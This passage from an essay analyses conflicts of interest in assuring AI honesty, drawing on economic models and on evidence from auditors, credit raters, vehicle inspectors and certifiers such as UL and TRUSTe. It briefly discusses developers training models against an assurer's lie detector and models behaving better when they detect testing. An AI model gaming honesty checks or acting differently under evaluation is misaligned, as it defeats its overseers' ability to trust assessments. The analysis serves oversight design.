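Yet Strausz warns that the 2002 American law separating auditing from consulting could make auditors easier to corrupt, because auditors who can't sell consulting have less future profit to protect. The warning is fair but covers only one effect of the law. The separation also removes a way to bribe auditors, which makes honesty easier to sustain in his own model. Selling products to companies that the assurer does not assess avoids this trade-off, because it adds to the assurer's future profit without giving the assessed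 developer a way to pay bribes.

Strausz also concluded that honest certification tends toward monopoly. A certifier that serves the whole market risks all of its future business each time it lies for a single seller's bribe. When several certifiers split the same demand, each has less to lose and must charge more to stay honest.

### How much an honest certifier tells

A certifier can also withhold useful information from relying parties without lying. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier that can discover a product's quality and choose how much to reveal. In the class of markets he studied, a monopoly certifier makes the most profit by announcing only whether quality is above some minimum, and it still captures a large share of the gains from trade. Sellers pay for a certificate because buyers assume the worst about products without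 one, and a pass is enough to prevent that.

Later theory also favours simple tests. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. In practice, Underwriters Laboratory gives the products it tests pass/fail labels and typically keeps the exact results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*.

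For AI, this suggests that a certificate that a model "meets the minimum standard for honesty" could be true but of little use to a hospital choosing between two certified models. The honesty condition would not reveal this problem, because nobody has lied.

Vague certificates do have an advantage, however, because a certificate that reveals nothing is not worth a bribe. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Opacity and honest certification*, found that when sellers can invest in quality, buyers need some information to reward them for it, but less precise disclosure can make the certifier harder to corrupt. If an assurer published only broad grades, a developer would usually have little to gain from bribing it to report a lie rate two points lower, and honesty tests are rarely precise enough to support such small distinctions anyway. A developer whose model was just below the pass mark would still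 have a lot to gain.

Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. That model assumes a certifier keeps to the disclosure rule it has announced, so competition affects only how informative the rule is. Strausz found that honesty favours a single certifier, because certifiers in that model can lie and competition leaves them with less to lose. An assurer whose evidence sits on the developer's own machines looks more like Strausz's certifier, because outsiders can't easily check whether it followed its own rule.

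### When a good reputation fails to protect

Credit rating agencies earn most of their income from the companies whose debt they rate. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, they argued that the need to protect their reputations kept them from being lax. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested this argument in a model of a single agency that builds or loses its reputation over time.

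Research on credit rating agencies has found that concern for reputation keeps an agency honest only when a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, describe a possible cycle in which the agency earns trust by being accurate and then profits from that trust by selling inflated ratings.

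This supports the case for selling to customers whom the assurer does not assess, since they provide the kind of other income that can keep a rater honest. It also makes a good record less reassuring, because an assurer that has issued tough reports for several years may be waiting until its approval is worth more before lowering its standards.

Bolton and colleagues focused their own model on a different weakness, that the issuer sees a rating before deciding whether to buy it. They assumed that some investors understand the agency's conflict of interest while others take ratings at face value. The agency receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad. If a highly rated investment defaults, investors can tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, and if it lied, they ignore its ratings from then on.

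The agency inflates its ratings when the fee is larger than the loss it expects from damage to its reputation, which is the honesty condition in a slightly different form. Inflation is more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail, and for clients that bring repeat or larger business. A second agency can make matters worse, because the issuer can collect two opinions and publish only the more favorable one.

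Shopping among assurers can produce a false clean report even if every assurer is honest. Suppose a model has a serious honesty problem, and any competent assessment has a 30% chance of missing it. A developer that quietly commissions three assessments, whose errors are unrelated, has a 66% chance of getting at least one clean report to publish. The tests in this market are noisy enough for this to be a practical concern. Whether a developer can shop this way depends on who controls publication and when the assurer gets paid.

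### How well the models fit AI assurance

All of these models assume that customers eventually learn the truth and that the firm expects to still be in business to face the consequences. The AI market fits neither assumption well, and it also has few clients.

The largest accounting firms show how much protection a long client list can give. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) examined 6,747 American companies audited by what became the Big Five. No client accounted for even 0.2% of the combined sales of its auditor's clients. The average client accounted for about 8% of the combined sales of its local office's clients, though, and losing a large one could mean staff cuts and lower pay for partners. They found no sign that offices went easier on their larger clients. Even so, Australian guidance at the time suggested that no client should provide more than about 15% of an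 office's fees.

An AI assurer looks more like one of those offices than a global firm. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and an assurer that divided its work equally among four of them would get 25% of its fees from each, well above both the Australian figure and the 10% limit in the illustration. A vendor could get below the limit by selling to the much larger number of companies that use AI, whereas a pure assurer of frontier models has few other potential clients.

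For a nonprofit that charges no fee, such as Transluce in its pilot, M is the value of being allowed back into the developer's systems.

#### Rare and late exposure

The chance of exposure, p, matters as much as who the assurer's clients are. In the original example, lowering p from 5% to 1% would raise the loss needed to make honesty pay from $50 million to $250 million. Raising p to 25% would lower that loss to $10 million without cutting any product sales. Better checking could therefore do as much to keep an assurer honest as a complete ban on selling to the client.

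p is probably low now. Strausz's buyers learn a product's quality by using it, but a hospital may never find out that a model misled it. The developer may also have replaced the assessed version within three months, so a later failure would be weak evidence about the original report. Even when outsiders prove that a report was wrong, the assurer can reply that its detector missed the problem, which would often be true.

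An assurer that did not look very hard can also use that excuse. Strausz gives the example of a German laboratory whose 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease led the government to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle. He attributes the scandal mainly to cost-cutting. An AI assurer could also save money by searching less thoroughly, and if it found nothing, its search would be hard to tell from a thorough one.

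Fear of exposure may not produce accurate verdicts either. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* argues that a rater can care about its reputation without caring about reliability. An assurer with an alarming but uncertain finding might protect its reputation better by agreeing with everyone else, since nobody would single it out if they were all wrong.

Delay weakens the deterrent further. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a loss of about $81 million in five years is equivalent to a loss of $50 million today. The loss may also be temporary. Baghai and Becker's *Reputations and Credit Ratings* reports that after a procedural mistake shut Standard & Poor's out of much of one ratings market, the agency eased its standards relative to its rivals and won back some of the business.

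#### Young firms and their investors

A young assurer has little existing business to lose, so L is small. But it may expect to grow quickly, and a scandal could destroy all of that future profit. The results of Mathis and colleagues even suggest that a firm still building its reputation may be more careful than one with an excellent reputation to exploit. If investors value the young assurer mainly for its software, though, its incentive to be honest depends mostly on how much of the software business would survive the discovery that one of its reports was false.

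Investors also affect how far ahead the firm plans. A founder who expects to run it for 20 years will bear most of the cost of a lie, but an owner who plans to sell in two years may not. If only a quarter of exposures would come before the sale, the owner in the original example has a 1.25% chance of being caught before selling, and the loss needed to make honesty pay rises to $200 million. A careful buyer would pay less for a firm that had issued false reports, but the seller has a strong incentive to hide them.

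The problem is greater when the assurer's likely buyer is the developer it is assessing, as could have been the case when OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire. Suppose the assurer's owners would gain $1 billion from selling the company to the developer, and a bad verdict would make that sale one percentage point less likely. This adds $10 million to the average cost of honesty, four times the $2.5 million in the original example, and the loss needed to make honesty pay rises to $250 million. The owners could face this temptation even if the developer had never bought the assurer's products.

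## What happened when auditors, raters and inspectors sold other services

If selling products to an assessed client makes an assurer lenient, industries where assurers have done this for decades should show signs of it. Researchers have looked for this leniency among company auditors, credit rating agencies and vehicle inspectors. The evidence is strongest for credit ratings and most disputed for auditors.

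### Company auditors

The best-known case is Enron, which in 2000 paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year amid an accounting scandal, and Andersen did not last much longer. The $27 million may have bought Andersen's silence, as many people concluded, but Andersen would have had $25 million a year to lose even without any consulting work. We also can't tell from one case how many auditors sold as much consulting and stayed honest.

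In 2001, American companies began disclosing how much they paid their auditors for other services, under a new rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Researchers could then compare large numbers of companies, but they could not directly observe whether auditors were being lenient, and they disagreed about what evidence would show it.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson looked in company accounts for signs that managers may have adjusted profits (*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, 2002). One sign was a profit that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. Another was large discretionary accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' judgement, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay. Both signs were stronger at companies that paid their auditor more for other services,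 and weaker at companies that paid more for the audit itself.

The result for audit fees doesn't fit the honesty condition well, because the condition treats a dollar of profit as equally tempting whether it comes from assurance or products. The mismatch probably arises because a larger audit fee also pays for more checking, whereas a consulting fee may not.

Investors seem to have shared the suspicion. *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports "modest evidence" that companies' shares tended to do worse than their peers' on the day they disclosed higher non-audit fees than expected. The accounting results also have a weakness. A company that buys a lot of consulting may be in the middle of a merger or installing new systems, and either could produce unusual accruals even with an honest auditor.

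DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, looked instead at going-concern opinions, the public warnings that auditors are supposed to issue when they doubt a client will survive. Clients dread these warnings, so if non-audit fees made auditors lenient, those who earned higher fees should have issued fewer. DeFond and his co-authors found no significant link, and concluded that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by going easy on a client. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also reports no significant link for American manufacturers in financial trouble, though companies that paid more for the audit itself were more likely to get a warning.

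A third group looked for audits that had demonstrably failed. In *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared the fees paid to auditors by companies that later had to correct their published accounts with those paid by similar companies that did not. The sample had 382 companies that restated and 443 that did not, according to Accountancy.com.pk's *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*. They found no clear link between restatements and fees for designing financial information systems, one of the services that critics worried about most. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor restated less often.

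This is the most direct evidence that other services can be harmless, but a restatement happens only if somebody finds the error. An auditor who successfully helped a client hide a problem would count as a good auditor in this study. One of the researchers, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, held a chair in auditing named after the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Palmrose had also co-written an article criticising the SEC for suggesting that large non-audit fees were in themselves a sign of lost independence, though neither fact makes the data wrong.

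The three findings could all be true. When a company goes bankrupt without a going-concern warning, everyone can see which auditor failed to give one, but it is hard to prove that an auditor accepted a slightly generous estimate of unpaid bills. In the honesty condition, the chance of exposure, p, is therefore fairly high for the missing warning and close to zero for the estimate. Consulting fees might affect small judgements without affecting the most visible verdicts. If AI assurers behave the same way, a firm that sells tools to a developer is more likely to round down the lie rate of the developer's model than to pass a model it knows to be deceptive.

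That reading is only a guess, and it holds only if the null results are real. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that studies found no link because their measures were too weak to detect one.

### Does other work make the audit better?

Auditors have long defended these sales by arguing that other work teaches them about the client. For example, auditors who also prepare a company's tax return reread many of the same records for a different purpose, and may notice something they missed the first time. The lower restatement rate among buyers of tax services is consistent with this argument, but it could also arise if better-run companies tended to buy tax advice from their auditors.

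Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange studied Australian audits of companies in distress and, unlike DeFond and his co-authors, found that auditors who earned more from other services issued fewer going-concern warnings. Critics would call that leniency, but an auditor could reply that it knew these clients well enough to tell which ones would survive, and so raised fewer false alarms.

The argument is at least as plausible for AI. Goodfire's staff will presumably learn things about OpenAI's models while helping to debug them that no visiting assessor could learn in six weeks. But that knowledge makes an assurer better at finding problems, not more willing to report them. A firm that knows where a model is weak also knows which tests would expose the weakness, and could leave them out.

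If an assurer gives its product customers better verdicts because it knows them better, rather than because it is lenient, those verdicts should turn out to be right. Company audits rarely allow a clean test of this, but credit ratings do, because borrowers either repay their debts or default.

### Credit raters in India

India's rating agencies sell risk management advice, industry analysis, IT services and management consulting, often to companies whose debt they rate. In 2010, the country's securities regulator ordered them to disclose which rated companies bought such services and what share of each company's payments went toward them. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used the disclosures to study 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015 and found that 473 bought other services from an agency that rated them.

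Companies that bought other services tended to be larger, more profitable and less indebted than other companies, so many of them deserved better ratings. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore have been badly misleading. The buyers' ratings were about three notches higher, even after the researchers allowed for differences between industries. (A notch is one step on a scale of about 20, such as from A to A+.)

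Baghai and Becker addressed this by using companies that several agencies had rated in the same year. They could then compare the rating from an agency the company paid for consulting with the rating from one it didn't. They also adjusted for some agencies being stricter than others in a given year. With both changes, the gap shrank from three notches to 0.3.

The average difference of 0.3 notches is small, but it was larger where a better rating was worth more. Some Indian insurers can count only corporate bonds rated AA− or higher towards their permitted holdings, and mutual funds can't buy debt rated below BBB−. Baghai and Becker looked at companies whose agencies disagreed and where at least one agency that the company did not pay for consulting had rated it just below such a threshold. The agency that the company did pay for consulting rated it about one notch higher. Baghai and Becker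 advise caution about this result because they had to use the ratings themselves to identify these companies.

Ratings also rose with the amount paid for consulting. The researchers equate a doubling of consulting fees with a rise of about 0.4 notches, which looks too high. Their regression uses the logarithm of fees, so a coefficient of 0.4 implies a rise of less than 0.3 notches when fees double.

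The higher ratings turned out to be too generous. Among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services were about one percentage point more likely to default within a year. The average default rate was 3.8%. If consulting had revealed hidden strengths, these companies should have defaulted no more often than the others, and perhaps less often. This is the best evidence against the knowledge argument in any of the three industries.

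The default result is less secure than the ratings result. A default is the same event whichever agency rates the company, so the researchers could not compare agencies using the same company, as they had with ratings. About two thirds of the observations with consulting payments were in the top two rating categories, where no company defaulted. Among the riskiest borrowers, the estimated difference was 12 percentage points, but that estimate is based on fewer than 50 observations of companies that paid.

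The high ratings may also have come before the payments, because a company might choose to buy consulting from whichever agency already rated it most favorably. Baghai and Becker found that last year's payments predicted this year's rating at least as well as this year's payments did, which suggests that the payments came first but doesn't prove it.

#### Small payments and small favours

The median buyer paid only about 520,000 rupees (roughly $7,600) a year. Under the honesty condition, no large agency would risk its reputation on a deliberate lie for that amount if outsiders had any real chance of discovering it. But nobody can prove that a single rating is a third of a notch too high. Detecting a bias that small takes thousands of ratings and careful statistics. When p is that close to zero, a small payment, or even the hope of a larger one next year, may be enough to sway a rating.

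The effect also appeared although the agencies sold these services through separate subsidiaries and had firewalls to protect their analysts from commercial pressure.

Baghai and Becker offer a second explanation that involves no favouritism. A company that hires a rater as a consultant may learn how the rater's model works and arrange its affairs to score well. They can't tell the two explanations apart with their data, and they consider the question of blame a distraction because investors get a less reliable rating either way.

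The second explanation is more worrying for honesty tools because it resembles training a model against a lie detector. A developer that uses a vendor's lie detector every day will learn far more about that vendor's methods than an Indian company could from a few thousand dollars of consulting, even if the vendor's staff are honest.

### Vehicle inspectors

Many American states let private garages run the emissions tests that cars must pass. Most of these garages also sell repairs, so inspectors often hope to win or keep the driver as a repair customer. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites studies in California, Mexico and New York estimating that inspectors fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail.

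Garages can make much more from repairs than from emissions tests. New York fixes the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Bennett's team cite an estimate of more than $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, with a typical gross margin of 50%. A garage that got all of that work would make about $1,100 a year in gross profit, roughly 40 times the price of a $27 test.

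A garage could also profit by failing the car and charging to fix it. An AI vendor has a similar incentive, since it can report that a model is deceptive and then offer to sell the fix. In New York, though, drivers can take a failed car to another garage, and they can get a one-year exemption if it still fails after $450 of repairs. Failing a car also made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that drivers in California were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them.

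It is hard to establish whether garages that sell repairs are more lenient in emissions tests than those that don't. Pierce and Toffel (2013), in *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, analysed millions of tests in a state that had outsourced the work to private firms. They found that strictness depended on what else a station sold and how its owners governed it, and that certain combinations reduced the temptation to be lenient. A station's other business can give it a reason to please drivers, but also more to lose if the state punishes it.

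California allows a more direct comparison because it licenses some stations to test cars but not repair them. Emissions fell much more among cars certified at these test-only stations than among cars certified at garages that do both. But the state sends many of the cars most likely to have high emissions to test-only stations, so those cars had more room to improve.

#### Competition for customers

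The New York study has much better data on a different question, which is whether competition makes inspectors lenient. It covers 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Stations can't lower the price of a test, which is fixed, but they can attract drivers by making the test easier to pass.

Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. About 93% of cars passed anyway, so with one more rival nearby, a station passed roughly one in 100 of the cars it would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times that average effect.

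Three further comparisons make it hard to explain this by differences between crowded and quiet neighbourhoods:

- Stations that inspect only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had rivals nearby. They have no customers to lose.
- For cars from model years 1996 to 2000, inspectors could fairly easily hide a fault by clearing the car's computer before the test. Each rival raised the pass rate of these cars by about 0.25 points. The rules made this trick harder for newer cars, and competition had almost no effect on them.
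- Competition had no significant effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch to another garage.

The result for older cars is the most useful one for AI. The same inspectors, still with a repair business to protect, were lenient where the test gave them discretion and strict where it didn't. An assurer has a great deal of discretion in an honesty assessment, since it chooses the scenarios, the grading rules and how hard to look.

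Nearby rivals affected new stations at least three times as much as established ones, so a young firm may not always be especially careful while it builds a reputation. New stations with no rivals nearby were about one percentage point stricter than established ones, but many new stations closed within a year, and those with rivals needed customers quickly.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile than the one failing car in 100 in New York. New York was already crowded with stations, while a single firm runs the inspections in about half of Chile's local markets. When the Chilean government allowed a new competitor in, the share of older vehicles that passed their full inspection at the existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For emissions tests alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to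 about 95%, so inspectors rejected about half as many cars as before. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the competitor opened, apparently because the existing stations wanted to be known as easy by the time drivers had a choice.

The jump in passes was largest where a competitor entered a monopoly, and further competitors added little. Barahona and his co-authors also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, where many firms compete. They conclude that inspectors in crowded markets are already lenient, so one more rival changes little. Local air pollution also rose by about 20% after a competitor entered, so the extra passes had effects beyond the inspection records. The researchers recommend giving each local market to a single firm, which is close to what Strausz's model of honest certification implies.

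Competition can make inspectors more lenient even when they have nothing else to sell. Sweden bars its vehicle inspection firms from running any other business, but its inspectors still passed more cars where they had more local competition. A ban on cross-selling removes the income from repairs, but inspectors still want drivers to come back next year.

Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, reviewed research on financial auditors, regulatory inspectors and auditors of factory working conditions. They concluded that monitors tend to be more lenient when they can sell other services to the companies they monitor, when they face more competition, and when they have a long relationship with the client. This agrees with the findings on Indian ratings and emissions tests, but Toffel also co-wrote both of the 2013 inspection studies, so the review is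 not entirely independent. Researchers disagree mostly about auditors, where the results depend on which services the auditors sell and how the studies measure a bad audit.

### Which market is most like honesty tooling?

| | Number of clients | How outsiders can check a verdict | Repeat business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | Thousands nationally, but a local office may depend on one | Bankruptcies and restatements, often years later | Every year, often with the same auditor |
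| Indian credit ratings | Thousands of companies | Public record of defaults, plus other agencies' ratings | Continuing, with consulting on top |
| New York emissions tests | About 600 tests a year per station | The state can inspect the station or retest the car | Every year, but drivers switch easily |
| AI honesty assessments | A handful of leading developers | Little, because the evidence is on the developer's machines | Potentially every few months, with each new version |

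Credit rating is the closest match to AI honesty assurance. A rater gives a graded opinion about a hidden risk, using methods that leave room for judgement, and may sell advice to the same client. The client can learn to game those methods. Investors also care whether a rating is accurate, as a hospital would care whether a report on an AI system's honesty is accurate, while most drivers only want their car to pass inspection.

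The differences between India's credit rating market and the market for AI honesty tools mostly seem to make credible assurance harder for sellers of those tools. Losing one client would hurt an assurer that has only four, while an Indian rating agency could lose any one consulting client with little effect on its business. An AI assurer's mistakes may also never come to light, whereas a rating agency's appear in a public list of defaults.

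Of these industries, emissions testing is the least like AI assurance in its number of clients and the easiest to check, which makes its record discouraging. New York's regulators carried out nearly 7,000 audits of inspection stations in 2010, at least one for every station, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition still made inspectors lenient. Chile may be a better guide than New York to what happens as more AI assurers enter the market, because few firms now do this work for the leading developers, and a developer gains much more power from having a second assurer to choose from than from having an eleventh.

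Nobody could currently repeat the Indian study for AI. Baghai and Becker needed several agencies judging the same company in the same year, disclosure of what each company paid for other services, and a public record of which companies defaulted. OpenAI's programme has four outside organisations, but they do different work under different terms. If two of them assessed the same version of a model for the same kind of dishonesty, and only one sold tools to OpenAI, outsiders could at least compare the two verdicts. They would need many such pairs to detect a bias as small as the one in India.

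## How certification companies won trust and lost it

Comparisons of thousands of audits or emissions tests can measure leniency, but they reveal little about why people came to trust a certifier. The histories of individual firms are more useful for that, although a few famous cases can't show how common failure is. Underwriters Laboratories has kept its good reputation for more than a century. TRUSTe, which certified websites, and TÜV Rheinland, which certified a maker of defective breast implants, both damaged theirs. The software startup Delve faces unproven allegations that it arranged hollow security audits.

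### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1893, fire insurers sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair. Electric lighting was new and started fires, and insurers paid for the damage. Merrill persuaded them to finance a small laboratory in Chicago, which began testing in 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

The insurers had an unusually good reason to want accurate verdicts, because they paid for the fires when the laboratory approved bad wiring and lost profitable customers when it rejected good wiring. They would eventually see the laboratory's mistakes in their claims, and they could act on them because they funded it.

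Manufacturers had to take UL seriously because insurers might object to a product it had not approved. They paid UL to test their products, and these fees gradually replaced the insurers' subsidy. UL therefore came to depend on the companies it assessed, as most certifiers do. A manufacturer might have preferred a more lenient test, but UL's label would have lost much of its value to all manufacturers if insurers had stopped accepting it.

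UL also charges for follow-up inspections. A manufacturer could send the laboratory an excellent sample and then switch to cheaper parts, so UL's inspectors visit factories without warning and compare the products there with the one the laboratory tested. If they no longer match, UL can withdraw permission to use its mark. An AI assurer could similarly retest the version of a model that customers get, but a model, unlike a toaster, can behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

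UL was a nonprofit until 2012, when it turned its testing and certification business into a for-profit company. Since 2022 it has consisted of three organisations. The nonprofit UL Research Institutes studies safety, the nonprofit UL Standards & Engagement writes standards, and the for-profit UL Solutions tests and certifies products. UL Solutions listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. UL Standards & Engagement sold the shares on offer and kept voting control of the company.

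UL Solutions' nonprofit owner can protect it from shareholders who want quick profits, but the owner also benefits when UL Solutions earns more, and it writes standards that UL Solutions certifies products against. UL Solutions also sells advice and software, which can create a self-review threat, and it now offers certification for AI. UL earned most of its reputation before it had this structure, so its history is only weak evidence of how strict a listed company that also sells advice will be with AI developers.

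### TRUSTe

TRUSTe began in the 1990s as a nonprofit that let websites display a seal if they met its privacy rules. Its founders included reputable companies that preferred private certification to the threat of regulation. In 1999 America's consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules. Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year.

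*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites certified by TRUSTe were safer than uncertified sites. The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. It entered a different email address in every form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 924 had TRUSTe's certification in January 2006. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of these as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified sites.

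A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found the reverse. TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal should have made shoppers more careful.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Dubious sites gain much more from a seal than famous, reputable shops do, so they will be the most eager to apply if the certifier doesn't check carefully. The same could happen with AI honesty certificates, because developers with poor reputations have the most to gain from them.

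The comparison has some weaknesses. It depends on only 50 untrustworthy certified sites, although only about 23 would be expected if TRUSTe's sites had failed at the same rate as the others. Certified sites also tended to be more complicated, which gave SiteAdvisor more chances to find a problem. When Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, the estimated difference was smaller but still statistically significant. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

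Replying to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It said that two of the four untrustworthy sites Edelman had named had left the programme, a third had never had a seal and was listed because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. It also argued that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, while an accreditation programme like its own would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

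That last point is a surprising one for a certifier to volunteer, but TRUSTe had a fair complaint about how people understood its seal. The seal certified that a site followed its stated privacy policy and gave users notice and choice. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. Many users probably took the seal as a sign that the site was generally safe, which was part of the reason websites paid for it. A certificate of AI honesty based on MASK, which does not penalise evasion, could mislead people in the same way.

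TRUSTe also had little financial reason to be strict. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman points out that tough rules are unlikely when certifiers earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe objected that complaints had led it to expel Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later sued. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had cleared Gratis in 2004, before the lawsuit revealed that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users.

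TRUSTe's seal seems to have become less reliable over time. Edelman checked TRUSTe's old membership lists against current safety ratings. None of the 28 members in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (The last figure is lower than the 5.4% for popular sites because it covers TRUSTe's whole list.) If users learn slowly, the good behaviour of early members can support the seal's reputation for years while worse companies join. This resembles the theoretical cycle in which a rating agency builds a reputation and then exploits it, although TRUSTe may not have planned it.

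A careful certifier may produce a better seal and still lose to one that is quick and easy. The Better Business Bureau's online privacy seal, a stricter rival, required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. SiteAdvisor rated only three of the 287 sites with the seal as untrustworthy, though the numbers were too small for the difference from ordinary sites to be statistically significant. Applicants faced a backlog and slow approvals, and the bureau later closed the programme to new members, apparently because so few sites had joined.

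In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to conduct more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013, and had let clients go on describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, replied that the missed reviews involved companies on multiyear contracts and that TRUSTe had reviewed "the vast majority" of them every other year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

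TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case, less than $200 for each missed review. The settlement also barred it from misrepresenting its process and required it to keep more detailed records of its work on children's privacy. Future violations could bring penalties of up to $16,000 each, which gave the company a much stronger reason to keep its promises.

TRUSTe's problems began before it became a for-profit company. Edelman's data come from January 2006, and the missed reviews began that year, two years before the conversion. TRUSTe's income already came from the websites it certified. A nonprofit that needs fees to pay its staff can be lenient for the same reasons as a company with shareholders. This also matters when judging Apollo Research, which has changed its legal form too.

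### PIP breast implants

In the European Union, makers of high-risk medical devices need approval from a "notified body", an organisation (often a private company) that a government has authorised to do this work. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German certification company TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV's job was to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design of the implants and carry out periodic surveillance. It did not routinely test the implants. PIP was filling them with industrial silicone that did not meet the required standard, and many thousands of women received them before the French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that staff had hidden the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

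PIP became insolvent, so patients who wanted compensation turned to the certifier. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed after the discovery, and sued TÜV for €40,000. According to Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, she argued that an inspection of PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone.

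Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what European law required. The CJEU ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take the steps needed to find out. The German court then dismissed Schmitt's claim.

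French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. In January 2017 the Toulon court ruled against TÜV again in a separate case, ordering it to pay about €60 million to some 20,000 women. France's highest court overturned the 2015 decision in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. Medtech Insight's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017) described the company as having "a nightmare time in national courts". Many of the women spent years not knowing whether TÜV owed them anything.

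The European ruling gives notified bodies a reason not to look for problems. A notified body must act on warning signs, but it has no general duty to look where it would be most likely to find them. If it doesn't check the invoices, it saves money and may never find a discrepancy that it would have to pursue or be held responsible for ignoring. European law adopted later in 2017 partly closed this gap by requiring unannounced visits at least once every five years.

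An AI assurer would have the same incentive under a similar rule. If it read a developer's training records, it might find that the developer had trained a model against its lie detector, but it would find nothing to pursue if it read only the developer's written policies. An assurance contract should therefore list the records the assurer must examine, whether or not it suspects a problem.

The case also shows how easily people can misunderstand an accurate certificate. PIP could have an acceptable quality system on paper and still make bad implants. Likewise, a developer could meet ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, while selling a model that gives deceptive answers. A hospital that saw the certificate might wrongly assume that someone had tested whether the model was honest.

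### Delve

Many large companies won't buy software from a supplier that lacks a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's security controls. Preparing for one can take months. Delve, founded in 2023, sold software that it promised would cut this to days, and in July 2025 investors valued the company at $300 million.

In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers accused the company of fraud (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The author alleged that Delve wrote auditors' tests and conclusions before the auditors had examined anything, and that it gave customers minutes of board meetings that had never happened. The author also claimed that more than 99% of Delve's customers over the previous six months had gone to one of two audit firms, and that these firms approved whatever they received.

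Established outlets reported the accusations without confirming them. The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, reported in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had quietly removed Delve from its directory. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, in the business magazine Inc., mentioned speculation that the accuser might have links to a competitor.

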